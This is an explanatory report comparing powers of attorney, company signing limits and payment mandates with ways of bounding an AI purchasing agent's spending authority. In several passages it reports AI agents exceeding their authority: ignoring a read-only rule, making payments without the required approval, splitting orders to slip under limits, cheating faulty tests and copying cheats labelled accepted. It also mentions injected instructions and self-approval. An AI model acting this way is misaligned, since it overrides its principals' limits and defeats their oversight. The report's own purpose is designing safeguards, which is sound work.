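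When a delegate has permission to make gifts, Section 217 caps each gift at the annual exclusion from federal gift tax, or twice that amount if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift for tax purposes. The cap refers to the tax code, so it changes with the tax rules without anyone having to rewrite the document. But it applies per recipient, so a delegate could in principle give the maximum to each of twelve relatives.

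A gift must also fit the principal's objectives, if the delegate knows them. Otherwise, it must be in the principal's best interest, considering his property, foreseeable needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and history of giving. Twelve gifts at the cap would probably fail this test if the principal's past gifts were birthday cheques. The principal may raise or lower the cap in the power of attorney.

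### Instructions and preferences in England and Wales

The lasting power of attorney starts with a broader grant, in which the principal can give authority over all his property and financial affairs and use a page of the form to set limits. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the document confers no authority until the Office of the Public Guardian, the government agency that keeps the register, has registered it. The American Act does not require registration, and a power of attorney normally takes effect when the principal signs it.

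The official guide, *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, says the principal may give the delegate instructions and preferences. Instructions bind the delegate, and the guide advises writing them with "must" or "shall". One of its examples requires the delegate to consult a financial adviser before investing more than £10,000. Preferences use words such as "prefer" and "would like", and the delegate should bear them in mind but need not follow them. For example, a principal might write that he would like to keep at least £1,000 in his current account, and the delegate could still go below that to pay for a boiler repair.

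Most people leave the page blank, and the guide does not discourage this. It warns that complicated or badly worded instructions can make the whole document unworkable, and suggests turning doubtful instructions into preferences. A rigid rule can do harm years later, in circumstances its author did not foresee, when the author can no longer change it.

Unlike an American principal, an English one cannot raise the legal limit on gifts. The delegate may give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, to people related to or connected with the principal, and may give to charities that the principal supported or might have supported. The value must be reasonable for the size of the principal's estate. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Giving gifts (web version)* suggests no figures and leaves the judgement to the delegate. It also reports a 2019 ruling by Judge Hilder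 that a principal cannot use an instruction to authorise gifts beyond what the statute allows. The principal can record such a wish as a preference, for example that his money should pay his grandchildren's school fees, but the delegate must then apply for approval to the Court of Protection, which oversees decisions for people without capacity.

Banks and other organisations can now read these limits online, because the Office of the Public Guardian has added instructions and preferences to the service that lets them view a power of attorney. The principal or delegate must first give them access.

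### Powers that start on a stated event

People who do not want a delegate to have any power until they need help can sign a document that takes effect on a future date or event, known in America as a springing power. The usual event is loss of mental capacity, which is hard to prove. Capacity relates to a particular decision at a particular time, so someone may be able to choose dinner but not arrange home insurance. A bank clerk may also get conflicting accounts, with a daughter saying her father lost capacity last week and the father saying he is well.

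Section 109 of the American Act lets the principal name a person, who may be the delegate, to certify in writing that the event that triggers the power has happened. If the event is incapacity, that person can also see the medical information needed to judge it. If the principal named nobody, or the named person cannot or will not act, a doctor can certify that the principal is incapacitated, and a lawyer, judge or suitable official can certify that he is missing, detained or unable to return to the United States. In England, banks sometimes ask for written confirmation, and bills go unpaid while the delegate gets it, which may mean asking a family doctor, a social worker or the care home.

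NCCUSL made immediate effect the default, reasoning that anyone the principal would trust with a springing power, which starts on a future date or event, should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one. In a survey cited in the comments, 61 percent of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23 percent springing ones, but 89 percent thought the law should allow springing powers. In Florida, springing powers are ineffective, with narrow exceptions (FindLaw, *Florida Statutes Title XL. Real and Personal Property § 709.2108*).

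An owner might want a similar trigger for an AI agent, such as one that raises its limit to 2,000 dollars an order while she is in hospital. The agent would probably learn of the event from a message, which anyone could write. It would be safer to copy section 109 and name a person, perhaps her business partner, who must confirm the event through the payment system before the higher limit applies. She should not let the agent certify its own trigger, although the Act allows a human delegate to do so. Software can more easily check a calendar date or a low stock count, if somebody keeps the stock records accurate.

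### Passing authority on

A principal chooses a delegate because he trusts her, which is a reason not to let her pass the job to someone he has never met. Under the American Act, she may do so only if the document expressly allows it. In England and Wales, the document may name a replacement, but the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not let it give the delegate power to appoint one. The delegate must not hand over particular decisions without authorisation, according to tri.x's online guide *Lasting Power of Attorney*.

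The line between getting help and delegating is not always clear. A daughter who asks an accountant to fill in a tax return still makes the decisions herself, but if she hires a discretionary investment manager, who buys and sells shares without asking her, she hands some of them over. Section 203 nevertheless lists hiring such a manager among the general powers that come with every subject. In England, at least one large financial institution has required an express instruction before a delegate may make new investments through such a manager, and *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* suggests taking legal advice on the point.

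AI agents routinely pass work to other agents. The bakery's agent might ask one agent to compare flour prices and another to book a delivery slot, and those agents might call on others. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a way to control such chains. It starts from the weaknesses of OAuth, the standard that many services use when a person lets one app act on her account in another. The app receives a token, a digital pass that states what it may do and for how long. A token's contents are fixed once the service issues it, a chain of agents needs several nested tokens, and an agent may come up with actions that nobody thought to list.

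Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, record each delegation as a link from a user to an agent or from one agent to the next. Every link carries conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent operate inside the company's network. The scope must narrow at each hand-over, which engineers call attenuation. When an agent requests a document, the system checks whether its delegation is valid, whether the conditions hold and whether the document is in scope. The agent must also satisfy the company's existing access rules. They support the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic permission models. Such proofs can show that the system applies the limits correctly, but the owner still has to choose suitable limits.

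Narrowing each agent's authority does not limit what several agents can spend together. Suppose the bakery's agent sets up ten agents and lets each spend 700 dollars. Each has less authority than the first agent, which can spend 800 dollars an order, but together they could spend 7,000 dollars, well over the monthly limit. Their spending has to count against a single total. The cap on gifts has the same weakness, since it limits the amount each recipient can get but not the total given.

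The other gap is that an agent from an unknown company, even with narrower authority, may be easier to deceive than the one the owner chose. The default legal rule addresses this by requiring the principal's agreement to any hand-over. A technical scheme could do the same by setting the permitted number of hand-overs to zero until the owner raises it.

### What the comparison adds to access permissions

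The most literal proposal is *Power of Attorney Model*, by the blogger Akram. He had connected Anthropic's Claude to his account on Slack, a workplace chat service, and meant it only to read. Claude ignored his file of rules and posted log messages to a channel, and he was then banned from that channel. He concluded that software needs something like a power of attorney, which a person signs before an authority that others recognise.

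In his model, a verifiable record shows which principal granted what authority to which agent, when and within what scope. The agent acts under its own name. Each service refuses any action outside the scope, checks that the principal has not withdrawn the grant, and brings in a human when the stakes are high. The scope narrows as authority passes from one agent to the next, unless the original grant allows otherwise. By default, the principal is responsible for what the agent does, with exceptions for fraud.

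Much of this goes beyond an ordinary access permission, which specifies the requests a service should accept but usually not what the user wanted done. A token that lets an agent place orders with the mill might still be valid after the couple has cancelled the wedding cake the orders were for. A power of attorney can state its purpose, and under the American Act it ends once the delegate has accomplished that purpose. Ibrahim and Li likewise want a delegation to define the purposes for which an agent may act, as well as its constraints. Software can easily check an expiry time or a network location, but deciding whether an order still serves the purpose often requires judgement. Akram accepts that services would need a reliable way to understand an agent's intent.

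In his Slack story, the rules allowed Claude only to read, but the connection evidently let it post. A connection without permission to post would have stopped the message more simply than a new kind of legal document. The power of attorney is more useful for acts that no single permission switch controls, such as accepting a supplier's terms.

### The bakery's grant

Written in the style of the American form, the owner's grant might begin with two subjects. The agent may order flour, dairy products and packaging from the three named suppliers, up to 800 dollars an order and 5,000 dollars a month. It may pay those suppliers' invoices for goods that have arrived. Below this would come the acts that the agent may do only if she has initialled the line:

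- buy goods that the seller will not take back for a full refund
- borrow money or buy on credit
- guarantee anyone else's debt
- renew or extend a contract
- pay a person or bank account that is not on her list
- pass any of this authority to another agent

This is stricter than the American Act, which includes borrowing in the banking subject and extending existing contracts in the subject of running a business that the principal owns alone. Only the last line appears in section 201(a). The Act's list mostly covers powers that delegates might use to enrich themselves or their relatives, or to upset an inheritance. The bakery's agent has no relatives, so the owner has more to fear from commitments that she cannot undo, or that cost her money long after the agent makes them.

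Her wording causes several problems. The dairy will not take back fresh milk, so the refund line blocks every milk order unless she makes an exception. If the line about credit read only "borrow money", the agent could reasonably think it was allowed to buy flour payable in 30 days, since the mill lends no cash. If the packaging contract renews automatically each March, the agent can commit the bakery for another year by doing nothing, so the owner also needs to instruct it to warn her in February. A fraudster could also email the agent a new account number, claiming that the mill has changed banks, and the agent might pay it because it recognizes the mill's name. The list of payees should therefore contain account numbers as well as names.

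### When the model has to interpret silence

If the principal does not initial a specific power on the form, the delegate does not have it. A delegate who wants to make a gift, for example, cannot argue that the principal would have approved, because section 201(a) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act rules out inferring that authority from a general grant. A bank clerk can check the form for the principal's initials. People may still dispute whether a sale to a nephew at a low price was really a gift, but a court can settle this using the statute and its comments.

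The bakery's agent has to classify each act itself, usually before anyone else sees it. Suppose the packaging firm's website offers 20 percent off to customers who "keep their plan active". The model may fail to recognise this as a renewal, or it may recognise it and conclude that the owner would want the discount. The second error is harder to remove, because the agent is useful only if it can fill gaps sensibly. Nobody wants to approve every delivery slot or every substitute for a box that is out of stock. Human delegates have to fill gaps too, because the American Act authorises them to do every lawful act within a subject. When the authorisation doesn't mention an act, both they and the model must therefore treat it as permitted if it is an incidental step and as forbidden if it is one of the listed acts. The model has only the wording to help it distinguish the two.

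Owners tend to mix rules and wishes in prompts, so the English distinction between "must" and "would like" is worth copying there. Clear wording helps, but the model can still misread a clear rule or, as in Akram's case, fail to follow it. That case is a single anecdote and doesn't show how often this happens. Ibrahim and Li argue that written guardrails alone are unreliable once an agent can use powerful tools, because text hidden in a document or web page can contain its own instructions. They would build the limits into the systems around the model.

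Controls outside the model can enforce some of the limits in the bakery's grant but not others. A bank can refuse overdrafts and payments to unlisted accounts, however the model has interpreted the grant. Software could check refund terms if sellers published them in a standard form, but otherwise the model has to read the small print. An email may be enough to agree to a guarantee or a renewal, and no payment system will detect it until the money falls due. For those limits, the owner's best protection outside the model is to send the grant to her three suppliers.

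## Signing limits and joint signatures in companies

Companies involve a second person in payments, a safeguard that the bakery's written grant lacks. Large payments need two signatures, and the employee who orders goods is usually not the one who pays for them. An AI agent in such a system can order, pay or approve, and its role affects how well the safeguard works.

### From the board to the bank

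A company's directors grant authority to spend by passing a resolution, a formal decision that goes into the minutes. The company turns this into an internal table of approval limits for its staff and a mandate for its bank. For the plumbing firm, which has two directors, a bookkeeper and a site manager, the two might look like this:

| Amount | Who may approve the purchase (internal table) | Who may release the payment (bank mandate) |
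|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | Site manager alone | Bookkeeper alone |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | Either director alone | Either director alone |
| Above $10,000 | Both directors | Both directors |

The bank knows only the right-hand column. If the bookkeeper releases 900 dollars for tools that the site manager never approved, the bank has followed its mandate, and the firm has to resolve the matter with the bookkeeper. Under the Turquand rule, the bank can usually also assume that the directors' meeting followed the firm's procedures.

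Larger organisations sort purchases by kind as well as by amount. UC Davis' *Automatic Purchase Order (APO) Limit* lets orders under $10,000 from outside the university's catalogue skip the central purchasing office, unless they are in a restricted category such as repairs. Equipment costing between $5,000 and $9,999.99 goes to a separate equipment office. Under Indiana University's *SOP-PURCH-02*, a fiscal officer and then an organisational reviewer check unrestricted orders below $50,000, without going through the purchasing office.

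Limits on amounts don't stop one person from both approving a purchase and paying for it. Suppose one of the plumbing firm's directors approves a 6,000-dollar boiler from a company that his brother owns. He can also release the payment, since the mandate lets either director pay that much alone, and he stays within both limits in the table. The usual remedy is separation of duties, in which one person requests a purchase, another approves it, a third pays, and a fourth reconciles the bank statement with the orders and deliveries. The approver can ask why the firm needs a boiler, the payer can refuse an invoice that has no approved order, and the reconciler can notice that no boiler arrived. A firm of four may not have enough people for this, but it can at least forbid the director who approved a purchase from releasing the payment.

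An AI agent tends to bring these duties back together. The bakery's agent checks the stock, decides what to order and pays the invoice, and it could easily do the reconciliation too. If it reads 70 kilos of flour in stock as 7, it will order too much, find that the invoice matches its order, and report that everything agrees. The owner would do well to reconcile the accounts herself, using the bank's statement and the mill's delivery notes instead of the agent's summary.

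### When the bank pays on one signature

A bank that pays without the signatures its mandate requires has broken its customer's instructions and would normally have to restore the money. An English court allowed an exception in 1928, in *CB Liggett (Liverpool) Limited v Barclays Bank Limited*. The company's mandate required two signatures, but Barclays carelessly paid cheques that only one director had signed. The cheques went to suppliers for goods the company had bought. Mr Justice Wright held that the bank did not have to restore the money, because the payments had settled the company's own debts.

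Tyree argues in *Is Liggett dead or just feeling poorly?* that this reasoning is weak because paying somebody else's debt discharges it only if the debtor authorised the payment or adopted it afterwards. Liggett's company had apparently accepted the benefit of the payments, so a court could easily infer that it had adopted them. But bankers came to treat the case as a general defence.

Later courts narrowed this defence. In *Crantrave v Lloyds Bank* (2000), the bank paid £13,497 from a customer's account to people who had won a judgment against the customer, although the court order for the payment never became final. Lord Justice Pill called it "a startling proposition" that a bank could pay third parties because it believed its customer owed them money. A bank now has to produce some evidence that a refund would unjustly enrich the customer. In *Swotbooks v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011),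 the bank paid an online bookseller's supplier against documents that did not meet the agreed terms. The bank argued that the bookseller's customers had already paid for the books, so a refund would pay the bookseller twice. The court rejected this argument because the payment had not discharged the debt to the supplier.

Suppose the bakery's mandate requires the owner to confirm any payment above 800 dollars, and the bank pays the mill 2,370 dollars on the AI agent's instruction alone. If she has baked with the flour and kept ordering from the mill, an English court would probably find that she had adopted the payment, and she could not make the bank refund it. If the money went to a fraudster posing as the mill, the payment settled no debt, so the bank could not rely on *Liggett*. A two-signature rule at the bank therefore protects the company well against paying people it does not owe,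 but much less against a real purchase that nobody should have made. Such a purchase has to be stopped before the order goes out.

### Authority that outsiders can look up

German law lets outsiders rely on a published form of authority called the Prokura. Its holder may carry out almost any transaction involved in running a commercial business, except selling or mortgaging land and a few fundamental acts such as winding up the company. The statute fixes this scope, and a company cannot narrow it against third parties. In an example from *Authorizations in Germany*, a guide by the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce, a merchant gives an employee a Prokura on the understanding that he will only buy goods. If the employee sells some instead, the sale binds the merchant, who can only pursue the employee for breaking their agreement.

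The company can, however, require two people to act together. It may grant an inexperienced employee a joint Prokura, for example, so that she can sign only with a more experienced colleague. The company must enter a Prokura in the commercial register and, according to lexmea's copy of the statute, *§ 53 HGB*, the entry must state if it is joint. A supplier can therefore check the register to see whether one signature is enough. German companies can choose how many people must sign but not how much they may spend, because an outsider can easily check for a second signature but cannot check a private budget.

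The register also protects outsiders after the authority has ended. If the merchant dismisses the holder but forgets to remove the entry, a customer who has not heard of the dismissal can still hold the merchant to contracts the former holder signs. A narrower German authority, the Handlungsvollmacht, needs no registration and can carry limits, but these do not bind a third party who neither knew nor should have known of them. English and American law treat private instructions similarly.

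Only a human being can hold a Prokura, so German companies cannot give one to an AI agent. Doing so would be unwise even if it were allowed, because no spending limit on the Prokura would bind third parties. An AI agent would be safer with a narrow limit that the register publishes and suppliers have to respect.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/25* (2025) creates a digital EU power of attorney that a company can use to authorise someone to represent it in another member state. A court, notary or other authority must first verify the identity, legal capacity and authority of whoever grants it. The document has fields for the person authorised, the scope and the type of representation. Authorities must accept it as evidence of that person's entitlement to act. It must work with the European Digital Identity Wallet, the EU's system for storing official credentials on a phone.

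None of this is in everyday use yet. The directive came into force on 30 January 2025, according to Linklaters' *Modernisation EU digital corporate law* (2025). It gave the European Commission until 31 July 2026 to adopt the template. Member states have until 31 July 2027 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 31 July 2028.

Even then, the document will cover only company-law procedures such as forming a subsidiary, opening a branch or merging across borders, so a bakery buying flour from across the border would have no use for it. The law professor Alfaro Águila-Real, in *The European Digital Power of Attorney*, expects the typical small company never to use it, and doubts the Commission's estimate that the wider reforms could save businesses 437 million euros a year. A separate EU plan for business wallets includes its own system of authorisations, but the member states' negotiating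 position is that this should not affect existing powers of attorney and legal mandates, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets*.

The same directive creates an EU Company Certificate that may be more useful to suppliers. It names the people who can represent a company and states whether they may act alone or only jointly. But it can be out of date, because a company has 15 working days to report a change and the register has another 10 after the formalities are complete to record it. A director who left a month ago may still appear.

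### A company record that software can read

The certificate covers only the company's official representatives, not the bookkeeper's 1,000-dollar limit or an AI agent's 800-dollar limit. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose that a company keep a single record that would include such limits. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, and their paper describes their own product. The record shows who may act, for what purpose, up to what amount and with whose approval. Each change creates a new version, so an auditor can check what authority someone had on any past date. A manager can give an AI agent part of her authority, and the system checks the agent's payments against the current version.

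In an invented example, Jane is the finance director of a company called Acme. She may approve vendor payments up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorises a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and forbids it to pass this authority on. When the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, the system sends the proposal to Jane and the second approver. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits.

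The system ties each approval to one exact payment by computing a short code, called a digest, from the payer, payee, account, amount and other details. Both people approve the same digest, and the software that sends the payment to the bank recomputes it before releasing the money. If a fraudster changes the vendor's account number after Jane has approved, the digest no longer matches and the approval process starts again. An ordinary two-signature rule is weaker because the second signatory may see a different version of the payment from the first, or the bank may receive a version that neither of them approved.

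The system also sets money aside before it authorises a payment. Suppose the agent has $5,000 of its monthly limit left and proposes two payments of $4,000 at the same time. The first proposal reserves $4,000, leaving only $1,000, so the second fails. If the software only checked the balance, both might pass, since each would be compared with the full $5,000.

In this design the AI agent never has the power to release money, and some evidence suggests that this matters. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four leading models on work in two simulated banks, where the agents needed approval through a queue before making certain payments. On nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, Gemini 4 Argon broke the approval rules in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one case, Gemini saw that a revised request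 was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, although it had authority for only $43,650. The simulated bank let the transfer through, but a real bank could hold such a payment until the approval arrived.

Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot stop authorised people from colluding or from being deceived into approving an invoice. It also does little to stop an agent that keeps each payment small. Acme's agent could pay a $12,000 bill in three parts of $4,000 and stay within both of its limits.

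### One purchase, three orders

The bakery has the same problem. It needs 2,370 dollars of flour for the wedding season, and because this exceeds the 800-dollar limit, the agent should ask the owner. Instead, the agent places three orders of 790 dollars. Each order is within the limit, and the total is within the monthly limit of 5,000 dollars if the agent has spent no more than 2,630 already. Organisations call this splitting and forbid human buyers to do it. Departments that split purchases risk losing their purchasing authority under LSU's *Split Purchasing*, and splitting is a crime in Arkansas, according to the state's *Small Order Purchasing Patterns*.

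An agent may split an order without intending to deceive, simply because smaller orders go through. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar behavior in an experiment. A customer-service agent with a $500 limit received a request for a larger refund, which it should have passed to a superior. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine of 60 trials the agent gave the customer a partial refund within the limit instead of following the procedure.

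Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, explain why better checking of individual orders cannot solve this. In their example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 an order and $250 a day, and it makes three purchases of $90. Each is acceptable, but together they come to $270. A check that sees one purchase at a time has no information about the other two, however accurate it is. Something has to keep a running total, and the owner has to decide what to add up. These are four possible rules for the bakery:

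| Rule | Three orders on one day | Three orders on three days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a month for everything | Allows all three | Allows all three | None, as the card already enforces it |
| $800 a day per supplier | Stops the second | Allows all three | Blocks an honest second order that takes the day's total above $800 |
| $800 in any seven days per supplier | Stops the second | Stops the second | Blocks an extra delivery in a busy week |
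| $800 for each known need | Stops the first | Stops the first | Somebody must record needs and match orders to them |

The seven-day rule probably gives a small business the most protection for the effort. It needs only dates, amounts and the supplier's identity, which the payment system already has. If the bakery normally buys 700 dollars of flour a week, the rule will seldom interrupt it. Raising the limit to 1,600 dollars would reduce interruptions further, but the agent could then place two of the three orders, together worth 1,580 dollars, before the rule stopped it. The software must also recognise when two accounts belong to the same supplier, or it will total each account separately.

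The last rule comes from the US Army's instructions for purchase cards. *Split Purchases* forbids a cardholder to break down a "known requirement" to stay under a limit. The rule applies even if the purchases are spread across different days, merchants or cardholders who share a supervisor, so it would also cover a group of AI agents working for one owner. But a buyer who places a $6,000 order on Monday and receives a new request on Wednesday for $5,000 of goods from the same vendor has not split a purchase, because he did not know about the second request when he placed the first order. This test is fairer than a running total but harder to apply, because it depends on what the buyer knew.

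An AI agent may leave better evidence of a split order than a human buyer does. If its records include a shopping list for 2,370 dollars of flour, written before the first order, the owner can reasonably call the three orders a split. Checking for a split before payment would require access to that list and a judgment about whether flour for a wedding and flour for Monday's bread are one need or two.

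Adding up orders does not catch everything either. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public procurement in Colombia, examined purchases priced just below the threshold for a stricter procedure. It checked whether the same public body had made another purchase of similar goods within 45 days. This was no more common for purchases just below the threshold than for much smaller ones. A second purchase from the same supplier was slightly more common, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2 percent, so splitting explained little of the clustering below the threshold. But officials increased the value of 48.9 percent of the contracts just below the threshold after the award, compared with 44.1 percent of those just above it. The bakery's agent could do the same by ordering 790 dollars of flour and then asking the mill to triple the quantity. To catch this, the software has to check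 the limit again whenever an order changes.

### Whether two approvals are independent

A rule that requires two approvals assumes that they come from two different people. In judy.legal's *Greenwood v Martins Bank Limited*, an English case about a joint account that needed the signatures of both husband and wife, the wife forged her husband's signature on eleven cheques. The bank therefore had two signatures but only one person's consent. An AI agent that can open its owner's email and click the approval link could likewise give both approvals itself. The second approval has to come through something the agent cannot operate, such as the owner's fingerprint.

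Two honest approvers may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10 out of every 100 bad payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss only one of the 10 that the first missed. If both find the same things convincing, the second might miss seven of them. If their mistakes are identical, all 10 get through and the second approval only adds delay.

Two copies of one model with the same information are an obvious risk, but using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agents had to credit a customer for two returned purchases and charge the processing fees. All four models tended to subtract the fees from the credit and then charge them again. They did this in 27 of 32 attempts, and in 23 of those the customer received the same wrong amount, $14,597.89. A second model that redid the sum would often have confirmed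 the first one's error. In another task, which divided $40,000 among business partners, Gemini got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, while Opus and Sol were right every time. A second model would have helped there if the owner had chosen Opus or Sol. In both tasks the models were doing the work themselves, and they might notice more errors when asked to check someone else's.

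Kurady and colleagues raise the same concern about judgements that have no single right answer, such as whether an exception is important. If the reviewing model has learned similar patterns to the model that made the decision, it may simply agree. They recommend basing the review on the written policy instead of on past decisions.

A study of AI agents working in teams, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), gives a more mixed picture. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made its code pass the faulty test had therefore cheated.

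Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. The models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

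In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked code written by agents running the same model. It approved only one of 172 cheats, which is evidence against the idea that a copy of a model must share its blind spots, at least when the fault is a plain breach of a written rule. But the record showed other agents how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there also cheated, although it was nearly always labelled "rejected".

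The study bears on co-approval only indirectly. None of its agents approved a payment after another had done so, the tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most of the agents also ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The results still suggest some simple precautions. The second approver should decide before it sees the first one's decision. The bakery's agent should not learn from a payment history in which earlier split orders appear as "paid". It may also be unwise to tell the agent that the system accepts any order below 800 dollars, since a similar sentence increased cheating in Vaid's experiments.

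Giving the second approver different evidence may help more than giving it a different model. Suppose a bakery's agent orders flour and notes that only 7 kilos are left. Two approvers that rely on this note will both approve the order, even if they use different models. An approver that reads the storeroom scales could find that the bakery has 70 kilos.

### The human who clicks through

A human second approver, though trained differently from a model, can easily end up relying on the same information. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application with five facts that should worry an underwriter, including a pending lawsuit and a large loss still under investigation. Several programs summarise the file in turn, each leaving out a little, and the underwriter receives a version with only one of the five. She reads it carefully and approves the application. More training or scepticism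 would not have helped her, because she never saw the other four facts.

Other approvers have the facts but stop reading them. If the bakery owner must approve every order and the agent places 200-dollar orders, she could receive 25 requests a month, nearly all for ordinary flour and milk. She will probably read each one less carefully than she would if she received only two requests a month, both for unusual purchases. A lower limit can therefore make her approval less careful, even though she sees more of the agent's decisions.

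A request that reads "Flour, 790 dollars, from the mill" looks normal, and the approver may not remember approving the same thing on Monday and Tuesday. If the request also lists the week's other orders from the mill and the week's total of 2,370 dollars, she can see that the purchase was split into three orders.

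## Payment mandates that fix the payee, the amount and the period

A payment mandate would spare the bakery's owner routine approval requests by authorising the payments in advance, which is possible because it leaves so little to decide. A daughter with a power of attorney chooses which care home to pay, whether to sell the car and how much to keep in savings, whereas an electricity company with a direct debit only calculates what her father owes from a meter and a tariff, then collects it.

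Payment mandates differ mainly in how they handle a wrong amount. Some let the payment go through and return the money when the payer complains, while others have the payer's bank refuse the payment.

### Direct debit in the UK and the SEPA area

A British direct debit instruction names the company that may collect and the account it may collect from, but sets no maximum. A gas company that usually takes £90 could in principle take £900. The payer relies on the Direct Debit Guarantee, which every bank that accepts these instructions offers. The company must announce any change in the amount, date or frequency, normally 10 working days ahead. According to Bacs, the payment system that carries direct debits, the same notice period applies before the first collection unless the company and the payer agree on another. If the company or the bank makes an error, the payer's bank must refund the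 full payment immediately.

Access PaySuite's *The Direct Debit Guarantee* explains that the Guarantee has no deadline, so a customer can claim a refund years later. But it covers only errors. If the gas company announced a price rise and then charged the new price, a customer who objects has to complain to the company.

The rules of the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which covers euro payments in the European Union and several neighbouring countries, are more generous to consumers. A payer can reclaim any direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if she never authorised it, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)*. Her bank then has ten working days to refund her (Banco de Portugal, 2018). Billers give two weeks' notice of each collection unless they have agreed a shorter period, according to Worldpay's *SEPA eMandate and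 best practice*. The next edition of the rules takes effect in November 2027 (European Payments Council, *SDD Core Scheme Rulebook*, 2026).

Under SEPA, the biller keeps the signed mandate, so the payer's bank usually has nothing to check a collection against before it pays. The refund right makes up for this missing check. According to GoCardless, a company that collects direct debits for businesses, a payer who wants protection beforehand can ask her bank to accept only certain billers, cap the amount and frequency of collections, or block direct debits entirely.

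The European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit Business-To-Business Scheme Rulebook* (2024), in force since October 2025, sets out separate rules under which companies can pay each other by direct debit. GoCardless explains that the payer's bank must check each collection against the mandate before paying, because the payer has no right to a refund afterwards.

### Regular payments in the United States

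Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, requires a written authorisation that the consumer has signed or "similarly authenticated", according to the text published by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. An electronic signature is enough, and the consumer must receive a copy of the terms. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Preauthorized Withdrawals*, a biller cannot sign the form for a customer who agrees over the telephone. The same presumably applies to a biller's chatbot.

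When a payment will differ from the previous one, the regulation (published on eCFR) requires the biller or the bank to send the consumer notice of the amount and date at least 10 days ahead. The consumer can also choose to hear only about payments outside an agreed range. A household that sets a range of 60 to 140 dollars for electricity might then get notices for only the two unusual bills in a year, rather than twelve notices that mostly don't need attention. The designer of an AI agent could copy this arrangement.

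The American rules would not help the bakery. Wolters Kluwer's *Preauthorized Transfers to a Consumer's Account (Direct Deposits)* explains that they cover payments that recur at "substantially regular intervals" without further action by the consumer. That includes a monthly bill, but probably not payments for flour that an agent orders whenever stock runs low. Regulation E also protects only consumers, so it does not cover the bakery's business account.

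### Caps that the payer's bank enforces

For some years, British banks have let customers authorise automatic transfers of varying size between their own accounts, for example to move spare money into savings. On 2 June 2026 the UK Payments Initiative, a scheme run by banks and financial technology firms, extended these variable recurring payments to businesses and government bodies, as Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026) reports. The customer states once how much the business may take in each payment, how often and until what date, according to Salt Edge (2026), which sells software for such payments. The technical standard also has a field for a weekly, monthly or yearly limit. If a gas company with a cap of £150 asks for £900, the bank refuses, so the customer doesn't have to claim a refund.

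The first payees are utilities, government bodies, charities and financial firms, according to The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch open banking payment scheme*. Online shops will have to wait longer than many had hoped, according to Payment Expert's *Exploring the UK's cVRP moment* (2026). Payers get firm limits but nothing like SEPA's eight weeks to change their minds. Lewis Silkin's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* (2026), a law firm's note, advises participating firms to consider carefully how they will handle disputes.

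Australia's PayTo keeps the terms of every agreement in a central record, the Mandate Management Service. CommBank's *What are PayTo agreements* explains that the business drafts an agreement with its name, the amount or limits, the frequency, and the start and end dates. The customer then accepts or declines it in her bank's app. Under ANZ's *PayTo Terms and Conditions*, any deadline the business sets for her response can be at most five days. Once she accepts, her bank updates the record. Macarthur Credit Union's *PayTo Member Terms and Conditions* states that a payment can be made under an agreement only if that agreement is in the record.

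The payer's and payee's banks can therefore look up the same terms, which a SEPA consumer's bank normally cannot do. But the record contains only the agreements and changes to them, not the payments, as ANZ's *Learn about PayTo* points out. It would not show a customer's total spending under all her agreements.

Bank of Melbourne's *PayTo FAQs* states that PayTo payments do not count towards the daily payment limit, which customers may wrongly assume still protects them. A customer with a daily limit of 500 dollars who accepts an agreement for up to 2,000 dollars can lose the full 2,000 in one payment.

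### A mandate and an allowance in India

India has both a conventional mandate and an arrangement closer to pocket money. Both run on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant payment system operated by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). UPI handled 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026 (Seth, 2026, *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*).

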